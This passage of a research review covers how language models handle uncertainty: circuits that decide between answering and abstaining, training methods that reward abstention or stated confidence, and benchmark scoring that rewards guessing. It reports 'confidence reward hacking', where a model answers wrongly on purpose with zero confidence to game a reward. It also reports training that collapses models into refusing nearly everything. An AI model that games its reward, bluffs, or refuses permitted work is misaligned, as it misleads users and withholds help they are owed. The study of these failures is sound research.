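| Payoffs, confidence and principles | 36 | 20 | 9 | 35 |

The prompt added no facts, so GPT-5 mini must have had a usable signal of its uncertainty that its default answers did not express. The signal was imperfect. A calibrated model that followed the payoffs would have been right on more than 70% of the questions it answered, but GPT-5 mini was right on less than 65%. Simply asking a model to say "I don't know" when uncertain can make it decline too many questions. With that instruction, the older Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered only 0.2% of the questions.

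In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined the internal computations of ten instruction-tuned models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They gave the models answerable questions, questions with no definite answer, and questions that came with incomplete documents. Just before a model produced its first word, they compared its score for the most likely opening of an answer with its score for the most likely opening of an abstention. The higher score matched what the model then did in 97.6% of cases.

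The gap between the two scores also partly indicated whether a question was answerable. In random pairs of one answerable and one unanswerable question, the gap favoured answering more strongly for the answerable one about 81% of the time. It still favoured an answer on 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for one model to 41% for another.

Nguyen and colleagues then attached adjustable gates to the models' components and found that typically about 5% of them influenced the choice between answering and abstaining. Components that pushed towards answering tended to act in earlier layers, while those that pushed towards abstaining acted later and were often too weak to reverse the outcome. Strengthening the abstention components reduced unsupported answers from 30% to 20% but raised needless abstentions from 32% to 42%. A small classifier that read the components individually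 made the right choice 81% of the time, 12 points more than the models' own scores did, and reduced needless abstentions to 13%. On question sets it had not seen in training, the gain was about 7 points.

Nguyen and colleagues did not examine wrong answers to answerable questions, so their results may not apply to a wrong answer about a real person's birthday. They also did not compare the models with their pretrained versions, so they could not determine whether post-training weakened the abstention components.

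Errors about people may involve a different mechanism. Anthropic's 2025 work examined circuits that recognise familiar names, and Nguyen and colleagues report that hallucinations can result when such circuits misfire. Presumably a model can recognise a name even though it has few facts about the person. The familiarity signal would then be misleading, and strengthening it would not help.

If a model has a good signal of whether its answers are right but doesn't express it, the developer can train the model to hedge or abstain, and a deployer can change its instructions or withhold low-confidence answers. If the model lacks that signal, these measures would suppress right and wrong answers alike, so the product needs a better source of information, such as a database or web search. Many errors call for both remedies. Under the payoff prompt, GPT-5 mini withheld nearly two thirds of its wrong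 answers, but the rest still reached the user.

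## Training models to admit uncertainty, and how far it works

Developers can train a model to act on its own signals of uncertainty, either by showing it examples of abstention or by changing what reinforcement learning rewards. This turns some confident errors into abstentions or answers with a stated confidence, but it usually loses some right answers too. The methods differ in how many right answers they lose and in whether the developer or the deployer decides how cautious the model should be.

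### Examples of "I don't know"

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning. The developer looks for questions the model cannot answer, changes the target answers to "I don't know", and trains the model on them. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, compared R-Tuning, a well-known version of this method, with several alternatives. They sampled 256 responses to each training question and changed the target answer to "I don't know" only if none was right.

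On four sets of factual questions, answered without reference documents, R-Tuning cut Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's wrong answers from 61% to 11%, but its right answers also fell, from 23% to 10%. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct went from 53% to 34% wrong and from 32% to 20% right. The effect was much worse on school maths, which was not part of the training. The fine-tuned model declined 91% of the GSM8K problems and got 2% right, compared with 83% before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on factual answers without any abstentions also cut maths accuracy, to 16%, so the training had probably damaged the model's ability to solve the problems as well as making it decline more of them. Some of the refusals may therefore have been justified.

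Training a model to imitate refusals can make it refuse too often. The target is the same phrase for every unknown question, so the model may most easily learn that this phrase is often a good response. The labels also go out of date, because they record what the model knew before training, which changes what it knows. A question that the model answers correctly once in 256 attempts keeps its factual answer as the training target, so the same training teaches the model to state some facts it hardly knows.

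The share of abstentions among the fine-tuning examples matters too. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two versions of Granite-3.3-2B-Instruct, then applied the same reinforcement learning to both. For the first version, they labelled every question the model had got wrong with "I don't know", and after fine-tuning about 60% of its answers were abstentions. For the second, they gave that label to a random 30% of questions. After reinforcement learning, the first version got 21% of competition maths questions right and 34% wrong, while the second got 35% right and 26% wrong. The random labels contained no information about what the model knew, so they probably helped mainly by making abstention familiar enough for the later training to work on. The researchers tested on only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

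### Paying more for an abstention than for an error

Reinforcement learning can also distinguish three outcomes. A right answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs a penalty L. If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, answering has an expected reward of

p − L(1 − p) = (1 + L)p − L

Suppose a model in training earns 1 point for a correct answer, loses L points for a wrong one and gets 0 for abstaining. Answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only if the model's probability of being right is above L/(1 + L). The same threshold applies to tests scored this way. It is 50% when the penalty is 1 and about 91% when the penalty is 10. A model that is 70% likely to be right should therefore answer under the first penalty, where its expected reward is 0.4, and abstain under the second, where answering has an expected reward of −2.3.

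Wei and colleagues used a penalty of 1. Their training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples several responses to the same question and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. If the reward treats everything except a right answer as a failure, a wrong answer and an abstention score the same, and the model learns nothing from comparing them. Under the three-valued reward, the abstention scores higher than the wrong answer and becomes more likely. But if some responses in the group are right, the abstention usually scores below the average, and the model learns to attempt that question.

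They trained on one question set, CRAG, and tested on four. For Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, with retrieved documents to read, the average results per 100 questions were:

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38 | 54 | 8 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 52 | 48 | under 1 |
| Three-valued reward | 44 | 19 | 37 |

The three-valued reward improved on the original model in both respects. Compared with the right-or-wrong reward, which a developer would otherwise have used, it produced 8 fewer right answers and 29 fewer wrong ones. Without documents, wrong answers fell from 53% to 21% after training, while right answers fell only from 32% to 31%. On a set of CRAG questions that almost none of the methods could answer, the trained model abstained on 84.5% and was wrong on the rest.

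A higher penalty buys fewer errors at a rising price. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, trained separate versions of Qwen3.5-4B on the harder problems of MATH, a set of competition questions, with penalties from 0 to 10. Their results imply the following for every 100 problems:

| Penalty L | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | about 89 | 11.4 | near 0 |
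| 1 | 50% | 87.6 | 6.3 | about 6 |
| 10 | 91% | about 63 | 2.8 | 34.4 |

Raising the penalty from 0 to 1 prevented about five errors for each right answer lost. Raising it from 1 to 10 prevented one further error for about every seven right answers lost. The second increase is still worthwhile if an error does ten times as much harm as a right answer does good, but few developers know this ratio for every use of a general chatbot.

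The split between hard and easy questions was clearer on logic puzzles about people who either always lie or always tell the truth. With a penalty of 1, the error rate of a 1.7-billion-parameter model fell from about 15% to under 2%. The model abstained on about 60% of the hard puzzles and 10% of the easy ones.

When a model abstains, a deployer can also ask another model. Mohamadi and colleagues sent each MATH problem first to the most cautious version and passed it to a bolder one whenever the model abstained. This reached 90% accuracy with an average of 1.6 queries per problem. But the last version answers nearly everything, so most of the other 10% were presumably wrong answers. The sequence saves computing and recovers right answers, but it loses most of the cautious version's protection against wrong ones. Sending the remaining abstentions to a person instead of the boldest version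 would avoid this.

Rewards can strengthen only the responses that a model already produces. When Jha and colleagues gave Granite-3.3-2B-Instruct the option to abstain, it did so on 0.03% of maths problems. Reinforcement learning alone raised its accuracy from 46% to 66%, but the model no longer abstained, because it had done so too rarely during training for the reward to reinforce it. Some developers may therefore need a few supervised examples of abstaining first, despite the risk of needless refusals.

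### Rewards for stated confidence

A third method lets the model answer every question but requires it to state its confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their version Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR). Let y be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let c be the stated confidence, from 0 to 1. The reward is

y − (c − y)²

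The subtracted term is the Brier score, which meteorologists have long used to grade forecasts. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p − p(1 − c)² − (1 − p)c² = 2pc − c² = p² − (c − p)²

In the last form, the subtracted square is zero only when c equals p, so the model does best by stating its true probability. A model with a 60% chance of being right averages 0.36 if it states 60%, but only 0.20 if it states 100%. The maximum, p², rises with p, so the model still gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

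That second property depends on the first term of the reward. With the Brier score alone, a model could give a deliberately wrong answer, state a confidence of zero and receive a perfect score of 0, while an honest model with a 60% chance of being right would average −0.24. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call this confidence reward hacking and report that it occurs for some questions in practical datasets. They prove that the formula is safe if the weight on the squared gap is no greater than the weight on correctness. If the gap had twice the weight of correctness, for example, a model would score higher by failing deliberately on every question where it had less than an even chance of being right. Replacing the square with a logarithmic penalty, another common choice, also creates the problem.

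Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, each with eight paragraphs to read. For two thirds of the questions, they had removed one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer, so the model often had to recognise that its evidence was incomplete. Ordinary right-or-wrong training gave 63.0% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.37, while RLCR gave 62.1% and 0.03. They trained a separate model for maths problems. Its accuracy was 72.9% with ordinary training and 72.7% with RLCR, while the calibration error fell from 0.26 to 0.10.

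RLCR did not reduce wrong answers in these tests. The HotpotQA model was wrong on 38% of the questions, one percentage point more than the model with ordinary training. With RLCR, the model's confidence score gave some warning of wrong answers, but this helps only if the deployer shows the score or withholds answers scored below a cutoff.

A developer can also train a second model to judge the first one's answers. In the same experiment, this method had a calibration error of 0.07, nearly as good as RLCR's, but it requires running two large models. Asking the ordinarily trained model to reason about its uncertainty, without changing its reward, reduced the error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

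Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) derived the same reward differently in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*. They took the three-valued reward, assumed that the model answers whenever its stated confidence is above the threshold, and averaged the reward over all thresholds from 0 to 1. One version of this average simplifies to exactly the RLCR formula. A model that does not know how heavily its errors will be penalized therefore does best by stating its true confidence.

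Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on maths and tested it on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard problems. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the trained model had stated higher confidence in the right one about 90% of the time. The figure was 79% after ordinary training and 71% for the much larger GPT-5. They conclude that small models can surpass leading ones at judging their own uncertainty. GPT-5 still solved more of the problems, 68% compared with 39.5%, and it had only been asked to state its confidence, whereas the small model had been trained to do so.

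### Obeying a confidence target

Training a separate model for every penalty is impractical for a product that handles both trivia and medicine. Letting the deployer or user write a target into the prompt, such as "answer only if you are at least 90% confident", would be more flexible. Wu and colleagues tried this before turning to stated confidence. They picked a random target t for each training question, included it in the prompt, and set the penalty for a wrong answer at t/(1 − t), so that answering was worthwhile only when the chance of being right was above t. The target had no effect on the trained model's behavior. The model also refused too often when the target was zero and any guess was worth making. Mohamadi and colleagues had slightly more success using a single model for several penalties, but changing the penalty had only a weak effect on its behavior.

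He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, dated 26 October 2026, trace the failure to a step in GRPO. After subtracting the group's average reward, GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards vary. Take a group with four wrong answers and four abstentions:

| Target | Reward for a wrong answer | Group average | Standard deviation | Wrong answers after division | Abstentions after division |
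|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −1 | +1 |
| 90% | −9 | −4.5 | 4.5 | −1 | +1 |

The penalty is nine times larger in the second case, but the model receives the same training signal. The target affects the result only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions together. Such groups were rare and became rarer during training.

He and colleagues kept the subtraction and dropped the division. This created a new problem, because the penalty grows without limit as the target nears 100%. A target of 99% gives a penalty of 99, so a few such questions could dominate training. They therefore multiplied all three rewards by (1 − t)^b. This scales all the rewards for a given target equally, so it does not change when answering is worthwhile. They raised b from 0 to 1 during training, so that the differences between targets were large at first and the updates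 steadier later. When they restored the division, the model again behaved almost identically at every target, which supports their diagnosis.

The researchers trained versions of Qwen3 with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters on 30,000 maths and HotpotQA questions, then tested them on eight benchmarks. Raising the target accuracy for answered questions from 10% to 90% increased the smaller model's abstentions from about 19% to 49% of all questions. Its wrong answers fell from about 26% to 10% of all questions, but its correct answers also fell, from about 55% to 41%. At the 90% target, it answered 81% of the questions it attempted correctly. When the target was zero and the model had to answer every question, it was about as accurate as a model with ordinary training.

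A deployer can get much the same flexibility from RLCR by withholding answers below a chosen confidence. He and colleagues compared this approach with the prompt target, using a score that rewards right answers and penalises errors according to each target. Over all the questions combined, RLCR scored higher at 4 billion parameters (0.235 against 0.214) and the prompt target scored higher at 30 billion (0.261 against 0.236). The RLCR model gave confidence figures only in steps of ten percentage points, whereas the prompt-target model responded to targets one point apart. He and colleagues tested their own method on models from one family, and most of them work at ByteDance or did the research there.

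### Collapse into constant abstention

Training with three-valued rewards can also produce a model that refuses everything, as happened in Mohamadi and colleagues' puzzle experiment at a penalty of 20. At a penalty of 10, abstentions on easy puzzles rose to 97% early in training and then fell back to 10%, so a developer who stopped training too soon would have released a nearly useless model.

Che and colleagues explain how a reward meant to encourage selective abstention can teach a model to decline even easy questions. Suppose that half the training questions are easy, with a 90% chance of a right answer, and half are hard, with a 20% chance. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 4.5, answering gains points on average only when the chance of being right is above 82%, so the ideal model answers the easy half and declines the rest. But a model that starts by answering everything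 loses about 1.5 points per question on average. Training therefore reduces its overall tendency to answer, and because the same parameters affect all questions, the losses on hard questions also make it stop answering easy ones.

The training signal that should correct this then fades. Developers usually penalize the model for moving too far from the original model, and they rely on this penalty to prevent extreme changes. But if the model answers with probability a, the effects of both the reward and the penalty on that probability are multiplied by a(1 − a). This multiplier is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, but only about 0.001 when it answers once in a thousand times, so refusing everything becomes very hard to unlearn. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from negative towards zero, so a developer who watches only this number will think the model is steadily improving.

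Che and colleagues produced the collapse in Qwen2.5-1.5B with a deliberately chosen mixture of factual questions. They tracked 500 separate questions that the model usually got right. Within ten training steps, its median probability of answering them fell from 100% to under 1%. When forced to answer, it was still right 94–97% of the time, so it had stopped answering without losing the knowledge. In a control run, they removed the reward signal from only the hard questions, and the model kept answering the easy ones. A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model collapsed just as quickly, stayed that way for about 6,000 steps and then largely recovered.

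The theory requires that answering everything loses points on average, which helps explain Jha and colleagues' results on MedMCQA, a set of medical entrance exam questions. They deducted 1 point for an error and varied the reward for abstaining. With a reward of 0.3, answering scores better than abstaining on average only when the chance of being right is above 65%. Granite, which was right on 47% of the questions when it answered them all, ended up abstaining on every one. Qwen-3-4B-Instruct, which started at 67.5%, abstained on 41%. Its wrong answers fell from 32.5% to 10%, but its right answers also fell, to 48%. A developer should therefore compare a model's accuracy on the training questions with the threshold before choosing a penalty. This reasoning is also consistent with the success of Wei and colleagues, whose Llama model already gave more right than wrong answers to CRAG questions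 when it had documents to read.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation causes a related problem when a model rarely answers. A group then usually contains at most one answer, and the division makes every penalty act like a penalty of 1. A developer who wanted only answers more than 82% likely to be correct may therefore encourage any answer more than 50% likely to be correct. Dropping the division, as He and colleagues did, would restore the intended penalty but would not by itself prevent collapse, since Che and colleagues' experiments with whole models also omitted the division and still collapsed. He and colleagues may have avoided collapse because their training included many low targets, for which answering nearly every question gives a higher expected reward.

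Che and colleagues propose removing abstention from training. The model must always answer and report its confidence, and the deployer withholds answers below a confidence cutoff. The reward is close to RLCR's but gives correctness more weight than the squared gap between confidence and correctness. At equal weights, the best expected reward on a question is p², where p is the model's chance of answering correctly. This hardly changes when p is near zero, so the model gains little reward by improving on questions it nearly always gets wrong.

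In the smaller model, this raised the share of questions above the cutoff from 47% to about 80% and accuracy from 43% to 69%. The confidence values came from a simple classifier applied to the model's internal state, and Che and colleagues did not test confidence that the model states in writing. The repair also shifts responsibility for caution to the deployer, because the developer supplies a confidence value but the model answers every question unless the deployer sets a cutoff.

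### New subjects, documents and long answers

Caution learned in one subject carries over to others, but less reliably than the results within that subject suggest. The RLCR model trained on HotpotQA had an average calibration error of 0.21 on six other question sets, seven times its error on HotpotQA itself. That was still lower than the 0.46 after ordinary training and the original model's 0.40. Damani and colleagues acknowledge that the error on new subjects is often high and that the model may assign high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question. An initial round of training on supervised examples further improved calibration on new subjects but reduced accuracy there from 51% to 44%.

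The three-valued reward transferred well in some cases. Wei and colleagues' model, trained on factual questions, became slightly more accurate on GSM8K (from 83% to 85%), and its wrong answers fell from 16% to 13%. Mohamadi and colleagues trained on one set of medical questions and found a similar trade-off between errors and abstentions on another.

These experiments provide little evidence about tool use. In the ones that used documents, the model read text that someone else had selected. A product with web search must also decide when to search, whether a page is reliable and when to stop looking, and a reward for the final answer does not show which of these decisions went wrong.

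A long answer can contain both true and false claims, and replacing it with "I don't know" would discard them all. Wu and colleagues trained a model to attach a confidence to each step of a maths solution, so that an interface could highlight the doubtful ones. Because only the final answer could be graded, they had to combine the step confidences into one number. Multiplying ten confidences of 80% gives about 11%, which may be a fair estimate for the whole solution even if every step's confidence is much too high. Using the lowest confidence instead requires the model to identify the weakest step.

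With the lowest-confidence method, the model gave a correct step higher confidence than a wrong one in 79% of random pairs, up from 62% before training. GPT-5 judged which steps were correct, with access to the correct final answer. Maths solutions are an easy case because they have a final answer that can be checked, unlike a biography or a piece of legal advice. Che and colleagues limit their claims to answers that a program can grade.

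### Larger models and the errors that remain

Most of these experiments used models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than those behind the main commercial chatbots. OpenAI's SimpleQA results show a similar change, with gpt-5-thinking-mini making far fewer errors than o4-mini while giving almost the same share of right answers. But these two finished products may differ in many ways, so the comparison cannot show how much of the drop in errors came from rewarding abstention.

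Other tests of large models are less encouraging. Mohamadi and colleagues told 11 models about penalties of up to 100 points for a wrong answer, but the models typically still abstained on less than 1% of the questions and got more than 10% wrong. Che and colleagues note that at least 33 of more than 36 leading models had negative scores on AA-Omniscience, a 2025 test of knowledge on which a wrong answer cancels out a right one. Developers have since released newer models, so these results do not describe the best current products. They suggest that in 2025 most commercial models still did not reliably admit uncertainty, despite the remedies described in research papers.

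Training has reduced how often models guess, but it has done less to help them identify the few obscure questions they can answer correctly. After maths training, Wu and colleagues' small model had a calibration error of 0.46 on SimpleQA, down from 0.82 and about the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro's. They take this as proof that calibration is a skill independent of factual knowledge, but the model answered only 6% of the questions correctly and was still far too confident. Their figures imply that a product using this model and withholding every answer below 50% confidence would still have answered at least 40% of the questions wrongly.

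He and colleagues' 30-billion-parameter model had similar trouble with SimpleQA-Verified, a corrected version of the same test. It got 8% of the questions right when it had to answer them all. When it could abstain, its accuracy fell short of the target by an average of 37 percentage points, which implies that only about 9% of the answers it gave were right. It made fewer errors because it answered less often, but it chose which questions to answer hardly better than at random. On HotpotQA, where the model could see whether the paragraphs it needed had been provided, the average shortfall was under one point.

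Greater knowledge seems to help. In Wu and colleagues' test, GPT-5 got 44% of the SimpleQA questions right. When a right answer and a wrong one were paired at random, it had given the right one higher confidence 84% of the time. But a product that withheld GPT-5's answers below 50% confidence would still have failed on 27% of the questions, either by giving a wrong answer or by withholding a right one.

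## How test scores reward guessing, and scoring rules that do not

Most benchmarks give a model one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Training a model to abstain usually lowers its score, because the model gives up some right answers and gains no points for the errors it avoids. Kalai and colleagues think this is why confident errors persist even though researchers have found many ways to reduce them. A few prominent tests now use scoring rules that deduct points for errors.

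### Why a guess beats an abstention

Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". The expected score of a guess is then its probability of being right. If a model can list every plausible answer to a question, and one of them is right, its best guess must have a probability above zero, however unsure the model is. With 365 possible birthdays, for example, the most likely date has a probability of at least 1/365. The best guess therefore always has a higher expected score than "I don't know".

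Kalai and colleagues prove this for any beliefs the model might hold about the answer, and it is true even of a model with no information. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with ten options per question, picking at random earns 10% on average, while admitting ignorance earns nothing. Better models will not remove the incentive because, as OpenAI points out, some real questions have no answer that a model could find, whatever its size or search ability.

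The proof assumes that the grader never accepts an abstention, but a few tests do. BBQ, a test of social bias, describes two people running from the scene of a bombing and asks which of them probably planted the bomb. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. The proof also describes the best strategy for a test-taker who wants points, so it matters for a chatbot only if the developer trains the model on such scores or uses them to choose between versions.

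### Two models on SimpleQA

Kalai and colleagues ran two OpenAI models on SimpleQA's 4,326 questions without instructions about scoring. The last column shows the score if one point is deducted for each error.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |

o4-mini scores 4.6 points higher than GPT-5-mini on accuracy, but 51 points lower when each wrong answer loses a point. A penalty of about 0.08 points per error is enough to put GPT-5-mini ahead, so o4-mini is the better choice only for someone who thinks a wrong answer does less than about a twelfth as much harm as a right answer does good.

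The researchers then told both models that only correct answers would earn credit and that they should guess if unsure. GPT-5-mini now abstained on 1.5% of the questions and got 21.8% right, while o4-mini got 20.2% right. o4-mini's original lead therefore came from guessing more often. GPT-5-mini had also mostly abstained on questions it would have got wrong. Guessing added about 62 answers per 100 questions, and roughly 9% of these were right, compared with 43% of the answers it gave before it was told to guess.

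Both models score below zero under the one-point penalty, so a program that answered "I don't know" to every question would beat them. That program would be useless, but the comparison shows that both models answered too often for a user who minds a wrong answer as much as they value a right one.

### Ten influential benchmarks

In June 2025, Kalai and colleagues examined four popular leaderboards and the ten benchmarks behind them. Two, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard, combine results from existing tests. The other two each rank models on a single test. SWE-bench has 2,294 programming problems, and Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 expert-level questions.

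Nine of the ten benchmarks give essentially no credit for an abstention. MMLU-Pro and GPQA are multiple-choice exams without an "I don't know" option. Omni-MATH and the hardest part of MATH compare the model's final answer with the correct one. BIG-Bench Hard and MuSR, two collections of reasoning tasks, also count only right answers. SWE-bench gives faulty code the same score as an admission that the model could not solve the problem. Humanity's Last Exam uses accuracy as its main score. IFEval checks whether a text follows instructions, such as writing more than 300 words without commas, and an abstention would hardly ever pass.

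WildBench, the tenth, is the only one that offers some credit for abstaining. A language model grades answers to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. The grading instructions suggest 5 or 6 for a fair answer with problems such as hallucinations, and 3 or 4 for one that does not help the user solve the problem. "I don't know" seems to belong in the lower group, so an answer with invented facts could score higher. This is an inference from the instructions, since Kalai and colleagues do not report submitting any abstentions to the grader.

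Using language models as graders creates a further incentive to bluff. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that such graders sometimes accept long wrong answers, even in maths, so a wrong guess may still earn a point.

The review by Kalai and colleagues supports the claim that the best-known scores rewarded guessing in mid-2025. Its ten benchmarks are a small sample, and HELM alone contains hundreds of tests, some of which accept "I don't know". But the ten were prominent. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro included results for GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, and OpenAI has published scores on several of the same tests. Kalai and colleagues included the Open LLM Leaderboard, which stopped updating in 2025, because it had been so influential. Developers now quote a partly different set of tests.

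### Rankings by user votes

Some rankings use people's votes instead of an answer key. On Arena's leaderboards, people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which, and vote for the better one. An abstention can win only if voters notice that the other answer is wrong.

Suppose one model abstains and the other gives an answer with a probability p of being right. Voters notice a wrong answer with probability d. If they prefer an abstention only to answers they know to be wrong, the abstention wins with probability

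d(1 − p)

If voters notice half of all errors or fewer, the abstention can never win more than half the votes, however unlikely the guess is to be right. If they notice 80% of errors, the abstention wins most votes when the guess has less than a 37.5% chance of being right. Voting therefore works like an error penalty that shrinks as answers become harder to check. The penalty is probably small for many factual questions, because people often ask chatbots about things they do not know.

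The finding that human raters mark down expressions of doubt supports the same conclusion, but the April 2026 rankings fit it less well. *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards* reports that GPT-5.5 ranked only seventh in Arena's text ranking on 27 April, while Claude Opus models held the top places in most categories. In a separate test of factual knowledge that month, GPT-5.5 guessed far more readily than Claude Opus 4.7. The Arena ranking shows that guessing readily is not enough to win, but it doesn't show that voters reward caution, because they also respond to tone, layout and usefulness. A better test would give voters the same answer with and without a hedge.

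### Error penalties and credit for abstaining

Kalai and colleagues trace the idea of deducting points for errors to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow on recognition systems that may refuse to classify an input. A test can create the same incentive not to guess by giving partial credit for abstaining.

Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0 and an abstention earns t. If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, answering has an expected score of p, while abstaining always earns t. The model should therefore answer only when p is above t. Now subtract t from all three marks and divide them by 1 − t. A right answer still earns 1, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer earns

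−t/(1 − t)

Neither step changes which choice is better, so the credit t has the same effect as an error penalty of L = t/(1 − t). Solving for t gives the correctness threshold, t = L/(1 + L), which is the same as in training with that penalty.

| Penalty for an error | Equivalent credit for abstaining | Answer only if the chance of being right is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
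| 3 | 0.75 | 75% |
| 9 | 0.9 | 90% |

Subtracting one point for each wrong answer gives what Anthropic calls the "net score", the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones. Smaller penalties can remove the reward for random guessing without making answers much more reliable. With ten options, a penalty of one ninth of a point makes a random guess worth zero on average, but it still rewards a model for answering when its confidence is only 15%.

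### Open rubrics

A model needs information about the penalty for errors to determine when a guess is worthwhile. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose open rubrics, which include the scoring rules for errors and abstentions in the question itself. A developer could add these rules to an existing benchmark without writing new questions. With no penalty, the added text would be an instruction to make a best guess. With a penalty of 3, it would specify that an abstention earns 75% of the credit.

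In February 2026, they tested whether this would make a method that reduces errors more attractive to adopt. They used SimpleQA and four leading models of the time: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The method was a consistency check in which a model answers the question twice and then judges whether its two answers agree. If they do, the system gives the first answer, and otherwise it abstains.

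Each cell below shows the average score without the check and then with it. The maximum is 1.

| Model | Rule hidden, no penalty | Rule hidden, penalty 1 | Rule stated, no penalty | Rule stated, penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
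| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

When the questions did not mention scoring, the check lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. For GPT-5, it reduced right answers from 49% to 42% of the questions. But subtracting the second pair of scores from the first shows that it also reduced wrong answers from about 44% to 14%, preventing about four errors for each right answer lost.

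When the scoring rule was stated, the check raised all four models' scores, including at penalties of 3 and 9. Abstaining would have been pointless with no penalty, so in that condition Kalai and colleagues replaced the check with a step in which the model chose the better of its two answers. The gains there are less impressive, because a developer could use this step on an ordinary accuracy test too. The experiment shows that a system can adapt to a stated rule, but abstaining still lowers accuracy.

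Stating the rule helped even without the check. At a penalty of 1, Grok 4's score rose from 0.02 to 0.22 and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18. Claude Opus 4.5 gained most when told to guess, with its accuracy rising from 37% to 46%. It trailed GPT-5 by 12 points on the ordinary test but by only 4 when both were told that wrong answers carried no penalty, which means that much of its apparent lack of knowledge was a tendency to withhold answers.

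The models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, with one exception, but they still answered too often. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, which is worse than if they had never answered. Stating the rule can reveal this overconfidence, but correcting it may take further training like that used by He and colleagues for confidence targets.

The consistency check also needs three model calls per question and misses any error that the model makes twice. Kalai and colleagues chose it for simplicity and note that better methods exist. They ran the four models on default settings, so the scores are a poor guide to which model is best. Short factual questions also may not represent longer tasks.

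### AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks AI models, launched a test that penalises errors, called AA-Omniscience, in November 2025. The paper *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) cites OpenAI's September 2025 preprint for the argument that most scores encourage guessing. The test had 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health, business and software. A software agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources, and the researchers used leading models' results to make sure the set was difficult.

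The models cannot search the web or consult documents. The prompt tells them to answer only if they are confident and that abstaining is better than being wrong, but it does not state the penalty, so the rubric is only partly open. Another model then grades each response as right, partly right, wrong or not attempted. Let c, p, i and a be the numbers of responses in these four groups. The index is

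100 × (c − i)/(c + p + i + a)

and the hallucination rate is

i/(p + i + a)

The index is a net score from −100 to 100. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partly right answers and abstentions.

In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was right on 57% of the questions and had an index of 20, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard. The index is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so the model must have been wrong on about 37%. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026) gives its hallucination rate as 86%, which is that 37% divided by the 43% of questions it did not get right. About 39% of the answers it gave were false, if none were partly right, but a reader could easily take the hallucination rate to mean that 86% were.

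The same calculation works for two rivals, whose right and wrong answers follow from their published index and hallucination rate:

| Model, April 2026 | Right | Wrong | Neither | Index | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 20 | 86% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | about 55% | about 22% | about 22% | 33 | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | about 46% | about 20% | about 35% | 26 | 36% |

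Of the three models, GPT-5.5 has the highest accuracy, Gemini the highest index and Claude the lowest hallucination rate. If developers can choose which figure to advertise, each can truthfully claim to lead, whether on knowledge, reliability or caution.

Two models can also reach the same index in different ways. In the autumn of 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Google Gemini 4 Argon* reported that Google's Argon was right on 51% of the questions with a hallucination rate of 15%, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was right on 63% with a rate of 51%. These figures imply that Argon was wrong on about 7% and Astra on about 19%, so both had an index of about 44. They tie only for users who weigh an error as heavily as a right answer. With a penalty of 3, Argon would have scored about 29 and Astra about 6.

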